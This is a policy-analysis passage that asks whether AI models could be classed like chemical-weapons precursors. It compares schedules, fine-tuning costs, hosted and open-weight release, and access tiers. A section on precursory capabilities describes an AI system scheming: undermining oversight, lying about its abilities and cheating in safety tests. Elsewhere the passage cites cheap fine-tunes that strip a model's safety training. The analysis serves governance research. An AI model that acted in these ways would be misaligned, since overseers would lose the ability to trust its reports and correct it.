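In an appendix, Williams and colleagues compare their scheme with rules in other industries, using the EU's regulation on explosives precursors as their chemical example, not the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before selling certain chemicals that can be used in bombs, sellers must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and obtain documents such as a licence. They must also report suspicious transactions, including unusually large purchases. Sellers have these duties, even though they may never deal with the final user, because improper use further down the chain can cause serious harm.

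An exporter should do much the same with an order for thiodiglycol. This approach suits a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers better than the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot control whom a downloader passes the weights to.

Aviation offers a better way to grade the changes themselves. Regulators classify a modification to an aircraft as minor or major by its effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength, and they may treat a fundamental redesign as a new aircraft. Under that approach, a short fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards would be a major change, while months of training in a new language might be a minor one.

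Williams and colleagues also borrow from EU food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and which businesses it went to next. If people who modify models kept similar records, investigators could trace a dangerous model back to the original and warn others who had built on it.

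## Whether such models should be classed like precursors

Records like those in food law would help investigators trace a dangerous model, but a regulator would first have to decide which models need them. The Convention classifies chemicals mainly by how close they are to a weapon and how much lawful use they have. Regulators could apply both criteria to AI models. The duties the Convention attaches to each class would be harder to transfer, because they depend on being able to measure how much of a chemical someone has and take it away.

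### The cases side by side

| Case | Closeness to harm | Lawful use | Can anyone count it? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DF** | About one step from sarin | Almost none | Yes, by weight | Yes, by seizing and destroying it |
| **Thiodiglycol** | About one step from sulfur mustard | Moderate | Yes, by weight | Yes, until somebody uses it |
| **Novichok agents** | Finished agents | None known | In principle, but a killer needs very little | Only if somebody finds them |
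| **MegaSyn** | One changed function from poisonous designs, many steps from a weapon | Drug discovery | No | Yes, but similar open-source programs would remain |
| **gpt-oss** | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold even after expensive fine-tuning | Very wide | No | No |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Varies with the scaffolding | Very wide | Its developer can count users and requests | Yes, its developer can switch it off |

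The models differ in how close they are to danger and in their lawful uses, much as the chemicals do, but they cannot be counted in the same way. Article II of the Convention defines consumption as converting a chemical into another one, so a factory that consumes a tonne of thiodiglycol no longer has it. Neither using a model nor copying it uses it up. The Convention's thresholds of one, ten or thirty tonnes therefore have no obvious equivalent for models.

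Whether an AI model can be recalled depends on how it was released. A ship's crew destroyed 581 tonnes of Syrian DF in about six weeks, but nobody could destroy every copy of a model that strangers have downloaded. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than any chemical because its developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

### Three invented models

The OPCW's guidelines need some substitutions to fit AI models. A capability threshold can replace the listed agent, and one round of fine-tuning, scaffolding or changed settings can replace the final stage of production. The number of lawful users can replace the tonnes that industry produces. A modification could count as cheap if it costs less than $50,000, which a small group could raise.

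According to NACWC, states chose the scheduled chemicals based on their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility. A new AI model has no history of use, so its class has to depend on how close it is to being dangerous and on its lawful uses. The table applies these two criteria to three hypothetical models.

| | Toxicity-design model | General open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
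| **Lawful use** | 40 drug companies license it | 2 million downloads, for all kinds of work | 30 million customers, for all kinds of work |
| **As released** | Avoids toxic molecules | Lacks specialist knowledge of biology | Lacks specialist knowledge of biology |
| **Change that takes it over a threshold** | New settings, for $100 | Fine-tuning on specialist data, for $30,000 | The same fine-tuning, which the developer sells only to customers it has checked |
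| **Class under the guidelines** | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Schedule 3 |

If the danger is a poisonous design, the toxicity-design model is at the final stage and fits best in Schedule 2, alongside thiodiglycol. It does not belong in Schedule 1, because drug companies have a good use for it, and it lacks the mass market that Schedule 3 describes. If regulators instead measured closeness to an actual weapon, the model would probably belong in Schedule 3 or on no list, since somebody would still have to make the poison.

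One cheap fine-tune would bring the general open-weight model to its threshold, which would support placing it in a high class. However, its lawful use rules out Schedule 1 and counts heavily against Schedule 2. States faced the same conflict between danger and lawful use with phosgene and put it in Schedule 3, so this model belongs there too.

If the model already contains the biological knowledge and has only been trained not to discuss it, unlocking it would cost much less than $30,000. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Meta model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. A model that already contains the knowledge corresponds to a finished agent, so it would move from part B of a schedule to part A. It would stay in Schedule 3 because its lawful use is unchanged.

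It is uncomfortable that a model already able to help somebody make a weapon would fall into the least regulated class because so many people use it for other things. Light rules are easier to defend for phosgene than for such a model, since a thief has to take phosgene from somebody's stock and can use it only once.

Regulators could record how close a model is to a danger threshold separately from how widely it is lawfully used, instead of merging the two into one class. AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, recommends in its work on risk tiers (2025) that risk managers consider benefits once they understand the potential harms. Following that order, a regulator would first record how close the model is to the threshold, then consider its lawful uses when deciding how heavy the developer's duties should be. Wide lawful use could then reduce the developer's paperwork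 without making the model look safer on the record.

The hosted model has the same abilities as the open-weight one and a larger market, so it also goes in Schedule 3. But its developer can check who fine-tunes it, watch what they do and shut it down. The guidelines don't account for this difference because they have no criterion for who holds a chemical or how well they guard it.

A scheme for models could keep hosted and open-weight models in one class but attach a stricter duty to releasing weights, following the Convention's rules on transfers, such as the end-use certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals going to non-members. Running a hosted model resembles using a chemical on one's own site, while publishing the weights resembles a transfer to everybody at once, which no end-use certificate could cover.

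None of the three belongs in Schedule 1. That class would suit a model with almost no lawful use, such as one fine-tuned on weapons material and published for people who wanted weapons.

### The case for a precursor class

Several leading developers have adopted safety policies based on if-then commitments, under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. The protections are not required until the capability appears, so harmless models are unaffected. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing development unnecessarily.

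A commitment to protect a model's weights once it crosses a danger threshold can take effect too late if the weights are open. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January that is just below the threshold, and in March somebody spends $30,000 on fine-tuning that pushes it over. The commitment now applies, but the developer can no longer secure the weights because they are on thousands of machines. The Convention's negotiators listed DF, a sarin precursor, for the same reason, since a binary shell makes its sarin only in flight.

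*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also calls for measures that prevent severe harm instead of responding to it. It recommends thresholds with margins of safety and describes "good, not perfect" thresholds as acceptable when data are scarce. A precursor class is one way to build such a margin. Lowering the capability threshold would apply the full restrictions to more models, whereas a separate class below that threshold can carry smaller duties.

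METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses this structure in a sample policy, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. The policy sets "Pre-Hazard Thresholds", which have their own measures, below the hazardous-capability thresholds at which a developer might have to halt development or deployment.

Graded duties also need not amount to a ban. Thiodiglycol has been on Schedule 2 since the Convention took effect, and factories still buy it by the tonne. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a campaigning organisation, proposed graded safety levels for AI. A system with early signs of a dangerous capability, but still too unreliable to be useful to an attacker, would have to be on a national register and undergo safety audits. If a regulator put a harmless model in such a class by mistake, the developer would lose some time and money, but the people who depended on the model would not lose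 it, as they would under a ban.

The case for a precursor class is weaker where the law already covers what a model could become. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of systemic-risk models should fine-tune them in testing, as an attacker might. A precursor class would add most for models the code doesn't cover, such as an open-weight model trained with slightly less compute than the EU's threshold. It would also add a good deal in the United States, which has no general federal rule about what a model could become.

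### Four objections

Nearly every capable general model might qualify as a precursor. If $30,000 of fine-tuning can take one open-weight model over a threshold, the same spending can probably take competing models over it too, and a list of almost every model would do little to help inspectors decide where to look. The natural response is to keep the duties as light as those in Schedule 3. A developer could register its model, name a contact, and file the result of one standard test on a fine-tuned copy.

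This reply works only if the test is cheap. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an imagined adversary with a seven-figure budget, and a legal duty to test on that scale would drive small developers out. A public institute could run a common test for them, though it would probably find less than a well-funded attacker would. The results would also have to show which of the many registered models deserved a closer look, since membership in the class would not show this.

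Availability elsewhere is not a criterion in the Convention's guidelines. The operator of a thiodiglycol plant cannot avoid declaring the site by pointing out that other plants handle the same chemical. Some AI developers would still object that registering their model achieves nothing when people can get the same abilities elsewhere. Reflection cites "wide existing availability of comparable capability" as one reason for rating Beam's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", along with practical barriers outside the model. A class with light duties could treat Beam and its twelve rivals alike, and the regulator could then track the whole group's abilities as they rise.

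A harder problem is that models get closer to being dangerous as fine-tuning gets cheaper and scaffolding gets better. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe the same problem with limits on training compute, because more efficient methods would soon make any fixed limit obsolete. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. The panel could do so whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before.

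The equivalent for models would be a classification with an expiry date. For example, modifying a model enough to cross a threshold might cost $400,000 today, with the cost halving every six months.

| Months from now | Cost of the modification | Below the $50,000 line? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | No |
| 6 | $200,000 | No |
| 12 | $100,000 | No |
| 18 | $50,000 | Just reaches it |
| 24 | $25,000 | Yes |

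A regulator who reviewed the model once a year would find it clearly above the line at 12 months and well below it at 24, so the model would spend about six months in the wrong class. Reviews every six months would catch the change almost immediately. The Convention's procedure would be too slow, since its ordinary waiting periods alone take nine months.

A review is most useful while somebody still controls the model. Once a model's weights are open, the regulator can change its class but can't recall the copies, so the first classification must allow for later improvements. At the same rate of decline, a regulator who wanted two years of protection would have to treat a modification as cheap if it cost less than $800,000 on the day of release. Raman and colleagues recommend this kind of margin, but it would bring in many more models, which strengthens the argument for light duties.

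Copying also defeats the Convention's thresholds and inspections. Tonnage thresholds exempt small users because a small stock can do only limited harm, but one copy of a model can become a thousand overnight. An inspector who finds no weights in a building learns little, because the file could be stored elsewhere. Regulators would have to place the duties on those who still control the model, namely developers before release and companies that host models.

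Toh and Jain write that a host can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The host loses all of these powers over any copy that somebody downloads. Duties on hosts would resemble the checks that an exporter makes before filling an order for thiodiglycol.

But not everything goes through a host. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out a similar limit in proposals for companies that rent out computing power to check their customers as banks do. Those checks would miss anyone who owns the hardware. Retraining the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took only two graphics processors, which many private owners could afford. Control of open-weight models therefore depends almost entirely on the test before release. Weights can also leak, and some developers will publish them regardless of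 the rules, as Toh and Jain concede.

The last objection is that purpose matters more than the item. The same model can help one person design a vaccine trial and another plan an attack, so perhaps the law should punish harmful use rather than regulate models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) agrees that the model is a poor target, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. However, it argues that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so, because they raise costs for everybody who adopts the technology.

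The Convention's general purpose criterion bans the use of any chemical as a poison, while its schedules only guide inspections. An AI law could likewise ban modifying or using a model to cause mass harm, whether or not the model was on a list. Such a law need not burden ordinary users, just as someone who buys an unlisted chemical for a lawful purpose files no declaration with the OPCW.

Only part of the criterion would transfer, because the quantity of a model is no evidence of its owner's intentions, though its type might be. For example, a translation agency that trained a model on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses would need to explain why.

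Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility contains another test that could help. It covers equipment for the final stage of making Schedule 1 chemicals, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no lawful use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. States don't have to list the second kind of chemical first. A rule for models could cover any modified version that crosses a capability threshold and has almost no lawful users. It would then apply to a model fine-tuned for weapons work as soon as someone published it.

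### Capabilities, computing power and users

Other proposals also call for action before the final stage, but they apply the idea of precursors or graded classes to something other than the model.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, apply the idea of a precursor to abilities. They break a dangerous ability into the skills it requires, which they call precursory capabilities. This approach comes from safety analysis in nuclear power, not from chemistry. They give the example of a burglar, who has to be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and to pick locks before emptying a vault.

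Pistillo and Stix use scheming as their worked example, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. A system has to be able to reason about itself, and about how other people can affect it, before it can reason about undermining their oversight. Later skills include lying about its abilities and, eventually, cheating in safety tests without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones leading up to a red line, the point at which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

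A developer that found one of these skills before deployment would tell a government AI safety institute. The institute would guard the information more closely as the skill approached the red line and would share it with similar institutes abroad. The skills would therefore serve as early warnings that lead to a report instead of a restriction.

Article II of the Convention counts any reactant that takes part at any stage of production as a precursor, even if another could replace it, whereas a precursory capability has to be indispensable. This stricter requirement makes the tripwires less dependable than they may seem. If scaffolding can supply a missing skill, the model never has to acquire it, and the developer may have nothing to report. Fine-tuning can also add several skills after release, when the developer is no longer testing.

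*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a standard list of these skills and calls them "penultimate redlines". Pistillo accepts that the list would be incomplete, that experts might disagree about it, and that it would need frequent updates. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He suggests starting with the skills that experts agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and letting formal standards follow. This would be faster than waiting for a formal standard, but the companies that would have to follow the list would write the first draft.

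A list like this could help regulators run a precursor class. A tester could make the vague phrase "one step from danger" more exact by stating that a model has every component of a dangerous ability except one. The tester could then try to add the missing component and record the resources this took.

People who borrow directly from the Convention most often apply its precursor controls to computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on principles from the Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that the Convention's control of precursors is a strong analogy for controlling access to computing power. Their scheme would include a global register of chips, declarations of data centres, and challenge inspections of sites that a government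 suspects of exceeding the limit.

Inspectors can count chips and governments can seize them, which they can't do with downloaded models. But a limit on computing controls how developers make large models and does little about later changes to them. A limit low enough to cover a fine-tune of 10^21 operations would also cover a huge amount of ordinary work.

Chips are also unusual precursors because they can train one model after another, whereas a reactant is used up and becomes part of the product. They are more like the vessels in a chemical plant, which the Convention also controls, by capping their volume at a state's small Schedule 1 facility.

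Toh and Jain class AI systems by who may use them. Their scheme has three tiers of access.

| Tier | Intended for | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Learning** | Students, teachers and the public | Open, and anonymous if users wish | Open |
| **2. Exploration** | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration and monitoring that increase with capability | Open or restricted |
| **3. Frontier** | Vetted organisations | Recorded and revocable | Not public |

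Four considerations determine the tier: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use the system (D), and its purpose and demonstrated safety (S). Each gives a number from 1 to 3, and the highest number decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A tutoring system that scored 3 on capability and 1 on everything else would therefore be in Tier 3. Toh and Jain state that a harmless purpose cannot lower the tier that capability requires.

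Under the Convention, a dangerous chemical can be placed in a less strict schedule if it has wide lawful use. If chemicals were classed only by their greatest danger, phosgene would be in Schedule 1 because of its toxicity and its history as a weapon. Each country could then hold no more than one tonne of it, although world industry makes about 12 million tonnes a year.

The access tiers do depend partly on what a model could become. Toh and Jain ask whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If they don't, the model may move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. If this moved the invented open-weight model from Tier 2 to Tier 3, its developer could not publish the weights. That would solve the problem of recall, but it would be a much heavier restriction than light duties before release. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the most capable systems concentrates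 them in fewer hands, and hope that a broad Tier 2 and access for vetted researchers would limit the damage.

### Lessons from the Convention's record

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied the OPCW and four other arrangements for controlling weapons and sensitive goods. Their main conclusion is that agreements need a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until defectors exposed it. An AI treaty without verification could fail in the same way.

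They are less impressed by the OPCW's enforcement powers. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights or refer a case to the UN Security Council, but Russia used its veto in the Council to protect Syria. They recommend deciding in advance what an AI institution could do on its own authority and what it would have to leave to others.

Wasil and colleagues also look at why states join. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry in its member states, and an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications of AI. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has seats for every region, some of them for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI body might also give extra weight to the leading AI powers. They use nuclear and biological examples to argue that agreements must adapt to new technology. The long wait to list the Novichoks supports the same conclusion.

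Al Ramiah and colleagues seem too generous in counting the OPCW's authority to make challenge inspections among the powers that made these agreements effective, since no state had requested one by the end of August 2025. The power may have deterred some governments from cheating, but we cannot tell that from its record. They also credit the OPCW's checks with making it difficult to hide a weapons programme, but in Syria those checks found gaps in the country's declaration and could not resolve them.

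The lesson about verification is hard to apply to a class of AI models, because much of what the OPCW verifies is the quantity of a chemical at a declared site, and a downloaded model has neither a meaningful quantity nor a site. A regulator could verify that a developer had run the required tests before release and that a host was checking its customers, but not what people did with the weights once they had downloaded them.

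None of these works proposes putting AI models on schedules like the Convention's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the schedules as a lesson for controlling hardware, and it warns that all such analogies have significant limits. The Future of Life Institute's safety levels and Toh and Jain's tiers look more like schedules, but neither scheme puts a model in a lower class for having many lawful uses.
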